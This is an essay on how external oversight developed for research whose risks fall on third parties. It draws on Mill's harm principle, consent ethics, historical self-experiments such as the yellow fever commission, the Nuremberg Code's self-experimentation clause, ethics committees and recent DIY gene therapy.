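# When Researchers' Risks Fall on Other People: How Oversight Came to Medicine, Radiation, Pathogen Research and Frontier AI

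## Risks to oneself and risks to others

Scientific research can injure the people who carry it out, the volunteers they study, and people who have never heard of the experiment. For a long time, scientists who endangered only themselves needed nobody's permission, and some were greatly honoured for taking the risk. Outside rules later came to cover medicine, work with X-rays and radium, nuclear weapons laboratories, and research on dangerous microbes. They have begun to cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules came at different speeds and in different forms, and some researchers think they went too far.

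One simple explanation is that a field keeps its freedom as long as its researchers risk only their own health, and loses it when the risk reaches other people. Testing this explanation requires defining a few terms. A self-regarding risk falls only on the person who chooses to take it. A third party is anyone exposed to a research risk who neither runs the research nor agreed to be exposed. Under self-governance, researchers or their employers set and enforce the rules for themselves. Under external oversight, a body outside the research group, such as a regulator, funder, court or city council, sets or enforces the rules.

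### Mill's harm principle

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this distinction in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may compel an adult, by law or by the pressure of public opinion, only "to prevent harm to others". Concern for the person's own good justifies arguing, pleading and warning, but not compulsion.

Mill based this on consequences and expressly gave up any appeal to abstract rights. Adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than an onlooker does, Mill wrote, and a society that overrules them relies on general presumptions that it will often misapply. This argument fits some researchers unusually well. *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) gives the example of Barry Marshall, the doctor who swallowed a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to show its part in stomach ulcers. Marshall understood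 the likely effects much better than the medical colleagues who doubted that the bacterium mattered. The paper does not assume that every amateur with a gene-editing kit has the same understanding.

Mill accepted that nobody lives in isolation, and that a man who ruins his health also hurts his family, his creditors and, a little, everybody else. He counted conduct as affecting only the agent if it did so "directly, and in the first instance", and he thought society could tolerate the remoter effects. But he thought society could punish an agent who broke a specific duty to someone, so a soldier or a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. In his view, liberty did not protect conduct that brought "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to one person or to the public. Because this principle covers risk as well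 as damage, it allows a government to step in before a laboratory infects anybody.

Mill's response to the worry about bad examples is less convincing. Critics said that foolish conduct misleads the people who see it. Mill answered that they also see its painful results, so the example does more good than harm. That may be true of drunkenness, but a successful self-experiment has no painful results to see, and Pugh and colleagues take seriously the worry that patients who read about one will try something similar before standard treatment.

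Mill also held that harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so. He observed that the winner of a competitive examination causes real loss to the other candidates, and nobody thinks the law should prevent it. Sometimes people also behave better when left to their own discretion, or the attempt to control them does more harm than it prevents. A scientist can therefore argue that a safety rule does more harm than good without contradicting Mill.

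### What consent changes

Mill's protected sphere also includes conduct that affects other people, but only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation".

Mill's Victorian critic James Fitzjames Stephen thought it impossible to draw a line between acts that affect only oneself and acts that affect others. Saunders replies in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* that Mill did not need the line, and should have said that society may intervene only to prevent harm without consent, whoever suffers it. This version suits research better than the original, since few experiments of any size affect only one person, but many affect only people who agreed to take part.

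It also explains an odd case in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous and the man knows it, the officer may warn him but must then let him cross. Whether someone may be stopped from taking a risk therefore depends largely on what he knows about it.

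*The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) describes consent as a power to waive one's own right, so that an act that would have wronged the person no longer does. Consent is valid only if the person is competent, has and understands the relevant information, chooses freely and communicates the choice. Because people can waive only their own rights, a volunteer can accept an infection for herself but not for her flatmate.

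People disagree about whether there is also a limit on the risks someone may accept for themselves. Most regulations set no limit for consenting adults, yet most review committees reject some risks as too high. Segal and Wendler agree with the committees. They imagine a study that gives each of ten competent adults a 50% risk of death, in exchange for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If the illness is common enough, the expected benefit could outweigh the deaths. Segal and Wendler still reject the study, arguing that people make mistakes and are better off without the power to consent to such high risks. Libertarians answer that any such limit infringes a competent adult's right to decide what happens to their own body. If Segal and Wendler are right, outside rules can serve a purpose even when everyone at risk has consented.

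Researchers cannot ask everyone outside a study who might be put at risk for consent. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if everyone could veto every risk, any resident could stop anyone else from driving through town. Many philosophers still accept a right not to have risks imposed on one, although *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) observes that attempts to define it run into notorious puzzles. The encyclopedia entry suggests a right that gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of shared risks and benefits, such as one in which residents may all drive past each other. Laboratories fit this model poorly because the people who live near one do not expose its virologists to a comparable risk. In return for the risk they bear, they share in any medicine the work produces.

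Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, offers a way to avoid giving every affected person a veto. Requiring unanimous consent would stop nearly all research, since even a harmless trial makes parking harder for the neighbours. But citizens of a democracy already decide through their laws what others may do around them, so researchers who obey those laws have the community's permission. On this view, external oversight is how the public consents. The argument looks weakest for new fields, where there may be no relevant law because legislators haven't considered the risk, and for hazards that can reach people in other countries, who had no vote on the laws.

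### The circles of exposure

Research can put progressively wider groups of people at risk, from the researcher to colleagues, then recruited subjects, then the public. An invented example shows how one experiment can endanger each group in turn.

A virologist weakens a cold virus, hoping that it will protect against a worse one, and sprays it into her own nose. If she stays at home alone until the infection clears, that risk is self-regarding. But a technician cleans the bench where she grew the virus. He accepted some danger when he took a job in a virus laboratory, but nobody told him about this strain. Because a test on one person proves little, the virologist recruits twelve students, explains the risks and gets their consent. One of them goes home for the weekend while still infectious, and his grandmother catches the virus. Neither she nor the people who sit beside her in church on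 Sunday agreed to any risk. The risk doesn't have to spread in this order. If the virologist had taken a bus on the first evening, she would have exposed the public directly to the same virus.

Rules have been lenient towards researchers who experiment on themselves. Even the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles for experiments on people, left room for an exception where the doctors were also the subjects. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* (2014), a researcher's record of going without the vitamin folate, argues that the requirement of informed consent does not apply when experimenter and subject are the same person. Many universities still require approval for self-experiments, according to *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* (2023). Pugh and colleagues distinguish between performing a self-experiment and publishing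 it as science. They would often leave the decision to perform one to the individual, but think publication has to meet the standards of research because it can affect other people.

Colleagues are a mixed case. They know something of the danger and are paid to work near it, but they may have little say in how the work is done, and a colleague who was never told of a hazard is a third party to it. Mill held that the state may in principle require employers to protect workers in dangerous occupations, because how an employer treats workers does not concern the employer alone.

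An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve research on human subjects. This protects the subjects much more than it protects the public. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* (2008) points out that US federal research regulations mention a duty to minimise risks only to subjects, and that some writers have questioned whether committees should consider anyone else. In *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research* (2018), Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues wrote that risks to bystanders were poorly addressed. In July 2026, Steel wrote that US standards still set no specific limit on these risks and required no consent from the people who bear them.

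In some studies of possible HIV cures, volunteers interrupt their treatment, and the virus can return and pass to a sexual partner. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* (2019) introduces a case in which this happened. Partners normally do not know about this risk, and they gain nothing directly from the research, although volunteers in some of these studies can hope for remission. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* (2020) describes how researchers who deliberately infect volunteers can protect outsiders by strictly isolating the volunteers for as long as they are contagious and taking rigorous laboratory precautions. These measures can bring the risk to outsiders close to zero, but they place a considerable burden on the volunteers.

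### Six candidate triggers

A trigger is an event, a finding or a feature of a risk that leads to rules being imposed on a field from outside. Six possible triggers are worth testing against the history.

*Externalised harm* is damage from research that falls on third parties. It is the trigger for oversight that one would expect from Mill's principle, except that a legislature may wait for actual victims, whereas Mill would act on a definite risk.

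*Lack of consent* means that people bore a risk without agreeing to it, because nobody asked them or somebody misled them. It often accompanies externalised harm but can occur without it, as when researchers expose a town to a hazard and nobody happens to fall ill.

A harm is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it once it has begun. Any death is irreversible, but a case more distinctive of research is a release that continues by itself, such as an organism that multiplies outside the laboratory. Irreversibility strengthens the case for acting early, because compensation afterwards repairs little, but it does not settle how much evidence an authority needs first. One answer is the precautionary principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces in its standard form to 1992 treaty texts. Under this principle, authorities may, and often should, act on a scientifically reasonable suspicion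 of danger to health or the environment before anyone has proved that the danger exists.

*Scale* is the number of people a single failure could harm, and it can matter beyond its effect on expected deaths. The same encyclopedia entry compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who only minimises expected deaths must prefer the second. Many cautious people would choose the first to avoid the larger disaster, and the entry treats that choice as morally reasonable.

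A *visible accident* is an event that people outside the field can see and connect with the research. The most visible events are not always the most harmful. Slow-developing cancers may kill many people before anyone identifies the cause, while a spill that hurts nobody can get wide newspaper coverage.

*Loss of trust in self-governance* occurs when outsiders, or the researchers themselves, stop believing that the field's own rules are enough. Segal and Wendler object to using public trust as a moral reason for limiting risk, because trust depends on what the public happens to find out. On that view, a study could become acceptable merely because it was done in secret or during a war. This is a good objection in ethics, but for a historian the same dependence makes loss of trust a plausible trigger for oversight, since legislators also respond to what they have heard about.

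### Forms of oversight

Researchers and governments can respond in several ways. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), the record of a National Academies workshop on research open to misuse, lists options including laws, voluntary guidelines, funding terms and codes of conduct. Alta Charo, in remarks the National Academies also recorded, suggested thinking of governance as an "ecosystem" of many actors and instruments, of which law is only one. Five forms of governance matter most here.

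| Form | Who sets it | What can happen to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norm | Researchers, their societies and journals | Colleagues disapprove; a journal refuses the paper |
| Voluntary pause | The researchers, usually for a limited time | Loss of reputation, but no formal penalty |
| Funding condition | Whoever pays for the work | The funder withdraws the grant |
| Licence | A regulator | The regulator forbids the work or prosecutes |
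| Criminal or civil law | Legislatures and courts | Prosecution, or a claim for damages |

Researchers govern themselves through norms and pauses, while funding conditions, licences and claims for damages are external controls. Even a strict funding condition does not cover anyone who pays for their own experiments, whether a hobbyist or a wealthy company. A licence applies before the work starts, whereas a claim for damages comes after an injury. The victim must show where the injury came from, so such claims suit a burn from a machine better than an epidemic.

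Mill also proposed a lighter measure for the sale of poisons, a register in which the seller would record the date, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would cause honest buyers little inconvenience and make a poisoner easier to trace. Mill preferred it to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale. He argued more generally that governments can abuse a power to prevent wrongdoing more easily than a power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some wrongdoing easier and could be restricted on that ground.

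### What regulated fields cannot prove

Medicine, radiation work, pathogen research and frontier AI all came under outside rules of some kind, so they are a biased sample for studying what causes such rules. Even if a visible accident preceded the rules in all four, that would mean little if a dozen other fields had equally visible accidents and went on as before. The HIV studies are a small example of the cases this sample leaves out, in which harm occurred but no specific rule followed. A partner came to harm in research that offered the partner no direct benefit, and years later US standards still set no specific limit on such risks.

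Studying regulated fields can still rule out some explanations. If even one field acquired rules without an accident, accidents are not necessary for regulation, though no number of regulated fields can show that an accident is sufficient. The order of events also matters, because a rule that appears a year after a disaster may already have been in draft before it.

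## Doctors who experimented on themselves

In self-experimentation, the investigator is also the subject. Doctors in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did it openly and without asking permission. It was convenient, and many thought it wrong to try something on a patient before trying it on themselves. Brown's *Testing The Most Curious Subject* lists curiosity, desperation and belief in a hypothesis among the other motives.

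Doctors who experimented on themselves won admiration and then found it easier to ask others to take part. The Independent's *Full exposure*, on the science writer Lawrence Altman's study of self-experimentation, describes the practice as a bond with the patients whose co-operation the investigator will need next. Some doctors went further and treated their own exposure as moral permission to expose other people.

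### Pettenkofer's cholera drink

The German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and argued that it caused the disease. Max von Pettenkofer, a professor of hygiene in Munich, blamed local conditions in the soil. An 1886 notice in *Abstracts from Foreign Exchanges* called him "a bitter enemy" of Koch's theory. In October 1892, when he was 73, Pettenkofer took bicarbonate of soda to neutralise his stomach acid, then swallowed a culture of the bacterium. He said that if he died, he would die for science like a soldier on the field of honour. He got diarrhoea, recovered, and concluded that the bacterium could not cause cholera by itself. His assistant Rudolf Emmerich repeated the experiment and became much sicker.

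Pettenkofer was wrong about cholera, and his experiment could not have settled the matter. People differ in their resistance, so one man staying fairly well does not show that a germ is harmless. Other writers cited similar experiments in support of Koch. *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (Paget, 1904) quotes a medical textbook that cites the illnesses of investigators who had infected themselves in Munich and Paris as evidence that the bacterium causes disease.

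If Koch was right, the drink also put other people in Munich at risk, because Pettenkofer could have passed the infection to them. Under Pettenkofer's own theory the risk was small, since the germ needed the right soil to start an epidemic. His neighbours' safety therefore depended on the theory he was trying to prove.

Waldemar Haffkine, a pupil of Louis Pasteur, tested his cholera vaccine on animals and then on about sixty volunteers, as a step towards a much larger trial. Most of the volunteers were doctors and scientists interested in the problem. According to Haffkine's report, which Paget quotes, the vaccine did them no harm, and the next step was to move the work "to the East".

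### The yellow fever commission

In 1900 yellow fever was spreading in Cuba, which the United States had occupied after its war with Spain. Nobody knew how people caught it, and nobody had found an animal to test on instead of people. Pierce and Writer, in *Solving the Mystery of Yellow Fever*, recount that the Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay, who suspected that mosquitoes spread the disease, had already experimented on more than ninety people without their informed consent. The Italian bacteriologist Giuseppe Sanarelli had injected five patients, also without consent, with a bacterium he believed caused it, and three of them died. William Osler, one of the best-known physicians in America, said in 1898 that injecting such a poison without a man's agreement was "criminal".

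The US Army sent a commission of four doctors: Walter Reed, James Carroll, Jesse Lazear and Aristides Agramonte. When they decided to test Finlay's theory, Reed, Carroll and Lazear agreed to experiment on themselves. Agramonte had been immune since childhood. Reed then went back to Washington on other work. According to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *The U.S. Army Yellow Fever Commission in Cuba*, nine attempts in August to infect volunteers failed. On 27 August Lazear put a mosquito on the arm of Carroll, who doubted the theory, and four days later he did the same to a private soldier, William Dean. Both caught yellow fever. Lazear fell ill in September and died on the 25th.

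Accounts of Lazear's infection differ. His colleagues reported that a mosquito had bitten him by accident on a hospital ward. *News and Notes* reprinted the War Department's version, that he had seen the insect and deliberately let it feed. The department named a coastal battery near Baltimore after him in honour of his "self-sacrifice". The library's historians think he almost certainly infected himself as an experiment, but Lazear never revealed how it happened.

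The two doctors' illnesses were poor evidence. Nobody could reconstruct Lazear's exposure, and Carroll had visited Havana, where he might have caught the disease outside the experiment. The most convincing case was that of Dean, a private soldier, who said he had not left the garrison. The commission probably had no written consent from Dean, and his commanding officer may not have known about the experiment, so Reed disguised him in print as "XY".

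Reed came back in October with permission and money for a proper trial. He was 49, and after Lazear's death he decided he was too old to infect himself. He set up a quarantined station, Camp Lazear, and recruited American soldiers and newly arrived Spanish immigrants. On 21 November a Havana newspaper reported that the Americans were inoculating Spaniards with yellow fever. Reed, Carroll and Agramonte visited the Spanish consul and assured him that they used only consenting adults. The surviving contract with Antonio Benigno, a Spanish volunteer, is dated 26 November. The press evidently had some influence, though Pierce and Writer think Reed must already have discussed consent with the Surgeon General.

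Under the contract Benigno, who gave his age as over 25, agreed to experiments on how yellow fever spreads. He acknowledged that the disease would endanger his life "to a certain extent", but accepted the risk because he could not hope to avoid infection on the island and would get the best medical care in the camp. The commission would pay him $100 in American gold within two months and another $100 if he caught yellow fever and recovered. If he died, it would send $200 to a person of his choice. He would lose all these benefits if he left the camp during the experiments. Significance's *yellow fever experiments and early informed consent* puts the value of $100 at about $2,600 in modern money. Another Spaniard, Nicanor Fernandez, could not read and signed with a mark.

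This was remarkably open by the standards of 1900. Its weakest point was the claim that a newcomer was bound to catch yellow fever, which the commission's own experiment soon undermined. Twelve people in the camp had no immunity when the trial began. Reed's team exposed five of them to infected mosquitoes, and four fell ill. The seven who were not exposed stayed free of the disease. The penalty for leaving is also troubling, although it did not keep everyone there. Reed wrote that after the first four cases, several Spaniards "suddenly appeared to lose all interest in the progress of science" and left.

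The trial also tested the old belief that clothing and bedding carried the infection. Seven men, in three groups, spent a total of sixty nights in a closed hut full of soiled linen from yellow fever wards, and none caught the disease. Mosquito bites and injections of patients' blood produced fourteen cases of yellow fever at the camp. All fourteen patients recovered, which was partly luck. Pierce and Writer give a death rate of 5% where the disease is constantly present and up to 50% in epidemics among people without immunity. Even at 5%, the chance that all fourteen would survive is about 49% (0.95 to the fourteenth power). The commission's subjects were young and fit and went straight to bed when they fell ill, which may have improved their odds.

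The discovery led to a campaign against mosquitoes that almost rid Cuba of yellow fever. It also encouraged more experiments in Havana, in which an American nurse, Clara Maass, and two Spanish immigrants died in 1901. Hektoen International (2019) found no evidence that Maass had signed a consent form, but argued that her nursing had taught her what the disease could do.

In one trial that year, which tested a secret serum for a commercial company, the Spanish subjects signed contracts. *The Yellow Fever Experiments in Havanna* (1901), an editorial in the London weekly *The Hospital*, protested after one of them died. It accepted that someone might run a risk to gain immunity, but objected to healthy people "selling themselves" for money, and said it would have objected even if the man had lived.

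### Forssmann and Marshall

In 1929 Werner Forssmann, a young doctor at a hospital in Eberswalde, near Berlin, wanted to find a way to deliver drugs to the heart through a vein rather than by a needle through the chest. He had practised on a corpse and knew that French physiologists had done something similar in animals. His chief forbade him to try it on himself. Forssmann needed sterile instruments, and the nurse who kept them, Gerda Ditzen, offered to be the subject. In his later telling, Forssmann strapped her to the operating table and prepared her arm, but then opened a vein in his own arm instead and pushed the catheter in. He walked and climbed stairs to the X-ray department with the catheter in his heart, and had a picture taken as proof.

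Ditzen had volunteered for the dangerous part, and Forssmann tricked her so he could take it himself. He spared her the physical risk, but he also tied her down under false pretences, which she had never agreed to.

Forssmann later shared a Nobel Prize, and so did Barry Marshall, whose experiment with *Helicobacter pylori* was safer and better designed. In July 1984, as a junior doctor at Fremantle Hospital in Western Australia, he drank about a billion of the bacteria. An examination beforehand had shown that his stomach was healthy, and afterwards it became inflamed. He did not develop an ulcer, so the experiment showed only that the bacterium could cause the inflammation that he believed led to ulcers. Still, one person falling ill after a controlled exposure can show that a germ causes disease, whereas Pettenkofer's good luck could not show that his germ was harmless. Marshall too put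 others at risk, because *H. pylori* can pass between members of a household.

People remember successes like these, which gives them a flattering picture of self-experimentation. Histories rarely mention the self-experiments that found nothing and hurt nobody.

### Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code

After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 defendants, 20 of them doctors, for murderous experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judges set out the ten principles of the Nuremberg Code in their judgment of August 1947. The fifth forbids any experiment in which there is reason beforehand to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

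The exception grew out of a problem for the prosecution. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) describes how defence lawyers argued that other countries had also run dangerous experiments on prisoners, citing American malaria research. The prosecution's own first witness on medical ethics, the German psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, agreed that the American work was wrong. The prosecution then had to explain what made a risky experiment acceptable.

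Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, traces the wording of article 5 to Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, two American doctors who advised the prosecutors. Alexander proposed naming Reed's yellow fever experiments as an example of the exception. Ivy's version would have covered experiments like those on yellow fever, in which "the experimenters serve as subjects along with non-scientific personnel". Annas concludes that the prosecutors, and apparently the judges, wanted to stop the defendants from using the yellow fever work as a precedent.

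The defence raised the yellow fever experiments anyway. Ivy testified that he could not remember the details, but that nobody had carried them out under government or military orders. This was a strange answer, because the Surgeon General of the Army had asked for the commission and, according to Benigno's contract, the Secretary of War had appointed it. Ivy may have meant that nobody had ordered the volunteers to take part.

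Annas thinks the judges should have ended the article before the word "except". Every subject faces the same danger whether or not a doctor faces it too, and the doctor's courage cannot replace another person's consent. In life-threatening research, Annas writes, the investigator's participation "adds nothing to the ethical analysis". He thinks the prosecutors should have called Reed's work unethical, because subjects' deaths were predictable. He also points out that Reed, commonly remembered as a self-experimenter, never experimented on himself.

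Willingness to take part in an experiment is a good test of a researcher's sincerity. A doctor who joins one shows that he considers the risk acceptable, and he does not ask others to do what he would refuse to do. *DIY research*, from the British doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, quotes the researcher Thomas Chalmers, who held that you should not work on a trial unless you are willing "to be randomised yourself". But this willingness is evidence of what a doctor believes, and his belief may be false. Carroll let the mosquito bite him while doubting that mosquitoes carried the disease, and Pettenkofer drank the culture because he wrongly thought it could not give him cholera.

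The argument is especially weak when applied to article 5's exception. A doctor's participation can reassure a volunteer when the danger is uncertain. But the exception applies only when the researchers already have reason to expect death or disabling injury, so the doctor's participation can't reassure the volunteer.

The clause also does not say how many of the doctors must take part or whether they must run the same risk as everyone else. Read literally, it could cover a study with one doctor and a hundred recruits. People often read it as permission for self-experimentation, but the word "also", like Ivy's draft, suggests a study that includes other people. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) concludes from the judgment that the judges were writing principles for human experimentation in general. An exception made to deal with one awkward precedent therefore became part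 of a general code.

### Ethics committees and the lone investigator

No country has adopted the whole code as law, according to Shuster, and for a quarter of a century American researchers largely regulated themselves. In 1972 newspapers revealed that government doctors had watched syphilis go untreated in hundreds of Black men in Alabama for forty years. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, which made ethics committees a condition of federal research money. Later that decade, a national commission issued the Belmont Report, a statement of principles. In 1991 a group of federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule.

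Drawing on two historians, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) write in *Science Is the Thing* that the Nuremberg Code relied on investigators to govern themselves, while the Belmont Report came from a growing public belief that they were failing to do so. This change had little to do with doctors who risked their own health. They came under the committees because the new rules covered research on human subjects, and an investigator who experiments on himself is a human subject.

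Oversight was slow to reach doctors who experimented on themselves. In 1983 Henry Wagner of Johns Hopkins University had a colleague inject him with a radioactive tracer and scan his brain, just after the team had done the same to a baboon. The scan was the first to show dopamine receptors in a living human brain. Morris and colleagues think it very likely that Wagner had neither a consent form nor an approved protocol. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2005) requires staff who want to take part in their own research to apply to the ethics committee before they start.

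The hospital justified review by arguing that researchers excited by a new idea may overlook the danger to themselves, and that clinical research needs protection from its critics. It conceded that review might limit personal freedom but called this "the price one must pay". Boston Children's Hospital's *Investigator Self Experimentation Policy Procedure* (2024) applies even when the investigator is the only possible subject, and also cites the attraction of a new idea. The University of British Columbia's policy, *Self experimentation*, adds that committee review gives a neutral outsider the chance to object.

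Brian Hanley, William Bains and George Church take the opposite view. When the only subject is a genuine investigator, they argue, an ethics committee has no one else to protect, and institutions should stop the experiment only in exceptional circumstances. Hanley is not neutral, since he had himself injected with an experimental gene treatment a few years before they published.

Hanley and his co-authors also surveyed ethics committees by email. Lennon, Rigney and Molnár report in *The Regulation of Neuro-Hacking* that 37 committees in the Americas and Europe took part. Two-thirds had no specific guidelines on self-experimentation, yet two-thirds would require a review. Hanley and his co-authors found no link between having a policy and requiring a review. Committees that did not require one generally said that no law told them to. Several that did require one worried about driven researchers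 harming themselves, and one wanted another investigator to obtain consent if the method was risky enough. A sample of 37 is too small to show how committees behave in general, but the committees surveyed did disagree. Hanley and his co-authors also surveyed members of leading scientific academies. About half of those who replied had experimented on themselves, and roughly a fifth had done something serious.

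*Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* notes that US federal rules do not specifically address self-experimentation. Johns Hopkins takes this to mean that an investigator counts as a subject like any other. The researcher in *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* drew a different conclusion from a similar omission in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical guidance. He worked outside any institution and, instead of going to a committee, had a psychiatrist confirm that he was competent to judge the risks.

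Lennon and colleagues argue that informed investigators should be freer than ordinary subjects to accept risk, provided an institution supports and supervises them. Their main cautionary example is the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who went to Belize in 2014, after years of setbacks with patients, and had electrodes implanted in the speech area of his own brain. His brain swelled, he had trouble speaking, and one side of his face still droops. He has presented results at conferences but has not formally published them. Lennon and colleagues add that Britain, Australia and Canada have corporate manslaughter laws that might make a university liable if a self-experimenter died, though no court has tested this. A university can therefore have its own reasons to insist on review, even when nobody else is in physical danger.

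Hanley's argument is weaker when a second person takes part. Most medical research now involves a team, and a junior member may find it hard to refuse when the head of the laboratory has already volunteered. Davis's *Self-Experimentation* (2003) warns of undue influence in such cases. It also argues that an experiment on one investigator, without proper controls, usually produces too little evidence to be useful, and that the investigator may tolerate more risk than later participants or be medically less typical. Davis would discourage self-experimentation except in certain cases of unusual risk.

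Annas argues that a study in which several investigators test themselves is group research, not self-experimentation, and should go to a committee. He applied this even to three Danish doctors who soaked their feet in alcohol to find out whether they could get drunk that way. They reasonably expected no harm, but a small change to the plan, such as "eyeball drinking", could have made it dangerous. He thinks an investigator who experiments alone does not need review, because that is "self indulgence" and not research. This view is too dismissive of Forssmann and Marshall. Pugh and colleagues see no reason in principle to exempt self-experiments from ethical evaluation, but they do not think such experiments are always ethically problematic.

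### The Mudd Code

Morris and colleagues think the committees have become a problem. In 2006 Morris wanted to be a healthy subject in his own study of alcohol and the brain, with his students watching. The committee at Indiana University asked how he would "consent himself" and approved the plan only after the term had ended. Peggy Mason, a co-author, wanted to study students who had been struck by lightning but lost the chance because approval never came. Morris and colleagues also cite an experiment in which mock committees reviewed invented proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, the reviewers kept rejecting about the same share, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical.

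Their remedy is a set of ten principles, the Mudd Code, named after the auditorium where they first presented it. Committees would have to finish reviews quickly, with three weeks as the model, record their deliberations and open them to the public. Reviewers would sign their comments and justify each demand by the subject's autonomy, the balance of risk and benefit, or justice. Committees would not review research that is no riskier than daily life. Committees could not reopen scientific questions that other experts had already reviewed, and should give "maximal deference" to the informed wishes of subjects. They also want every committee to include a member who speaks for the value of the research. They would keep the committees and the Belmont Report, and do not ask for a special exemption for self-experiments.

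The complaint about delay is plausible, and a researcher hardly needs a form to explain a study he designed. But Morris and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the argument, several from their own disputes, so the cases cannot show how often committees obstruct good research or how much harm they prevent. Their historical examples are Forssmann and Wagner, who both survived and got important results, and they omit Lazear, who died.

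The code also does little to protect people outside a study. Under its principles, a committee considers only the risks to human subjects and respects their wishes. That would have suited Forssmann. A committee that applied the code to Pettenkofer would have asked whether he understood what he was about to drink, but none of the ten principles would have required it to consider the risk to other people in Munich.

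## Self-treatment and home gene therapy since 2017

An ethics committee usually has power over an investigator because the investigator has an employer, a funder or a product that needs a regulator's approval. People who work at home with their own money may have none of these, and they can now do genetic experiments. *Regulating genetic biohacking* (2019), by Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow, three American scholars of law and health policy, noted that genetic experiments which once took special training and costly equipment could be done for a few hundred dollars. Biohacking is their term for such experiments outside institutional laboratories, often by people with little formal training. US regulators have mostly left alone biohackers who experiment on themselves, and have directed their warnings at suppliers.

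### Halassy's cancer treatment

The best-known recent self-experimenter was Beata Halassy, a virologist at the University of Zagreb, who had a breast removed after a cancer diagnosis in 2016. According to Corbyn's *This Scientist Treated Her Own Cancer With Viruses*, the cancer came back in 2018 and again in 2020, and she could not face more chemotherapy. She decided to inject the tumour with viruses from her own laboratory. This approach, called oncolytic virotherapy, uses viruses that kill cancer cells and may also provoke the immune system to attack them. Other researchers were already testing it in clinical trials.

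*An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024), which Halassy co-wrote, describes her self-treatment. She told her oncologists about the plan, and they agreed to monitor her so that they could start conventional treatment if the tumour grew or the injections harmed her. Over three weeks she injected a measles vaccine strain seven times. She then gave herself three injections of vesicular stomatitis virus, an animal virus that at worst causes flu-like symptoms in people. She changed viruses in case antibodies to the first weakened its effect.

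The tumour swelled from 2.5 to 4.3 cubic centimetres in the first eight days, but had shrunk to 0.9 when surgeons removed it two months after the first injection. It no longer invaded the muscle beneath or the skin above. The worst side effect was a fever with shivering after the first dose of the second virus. When the paper appeared, Halassy had been free of cancer for 45 months. Her two earlier recurrences had come after intervals of 22 and 21 months.

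The shrinkage is fairly good evidence that the viruses worked, because she had no other treatment during those two months. The long remission is much weaker evidence, because after the surgery she spent a year on trastuzumab, a drug for tumours that carry large amounts of a protein called HER2. She had expected a type of tumour that few drugs treat well, and she started the injections before the biopsy showed that hers had become HER2-positive. A reviewer might reasonably have asked her to wait for that result.

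The ethics board that considered Halassy's report said it did not need to review a case of self-experimentation. She then had difficulty publishing the case because of concerns about the ethics of self-experimentation, according to Pugh and colleagues. One concern was that other patients would copy her before trying standard treatment. Her paper says that only a virologist could have done what she did. It also warns that self-medication with viruses should not be the first approach to cancer, but her example weakens that advice because she used the viruses first for this recurrence.

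Pugh and colleagues think the journal was right to publish. They point out that any report of a small experimental treatment might tempt patients, whether or not the subject was also the investigator. Few patients could grow the viruses themselves, so an imitator would more likely look for someone willing to supply them. Specialists can also make too much of a single case. *The 16th international oncolytic virotherapy conference*, a report of a meeting where Halassy spoke, called her results promising and cited the 45 months without mentioning the trastuzumab.

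### Injections on camera

In October 2017, during a live-streamed demonstration at a biotechnology conference in California, Josiah (now Jo) Zayner injected their own arm with DNA coding for CRISPR, a tool that cuts genes at a chosen place. Zayner has a doctorate in biochemistry and biophysics and runs The Odin, a company that sells home biology kits. The injection targeted the gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. Zayner admitted during the broadcast that it was unlikely to work.

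The same month, Tristan Roberts, a software engineer with HIV, injected himself on Facebook Live with a gene therapy supplied by a start-up called Ascendance Biomedical. He hoped it would make his body produce antibodies against the virus.

On 21 November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, posted a statement, *Information About Self-Administration of Gene Therapy*. The agency said that it considered any use of CRISPR in humans to be gene therapy, and that selling gene therapy products or kits for self-administration was "against the law". Zettler pointed out in *Decoding FDA's Statement on DIY Gene Therapies* that the agency did not say people who injected themselves were breaking the law. The FDA issued the warning after widely watched videos, but it mentioned no injuries, and nobody was known to have been hurt at the time.

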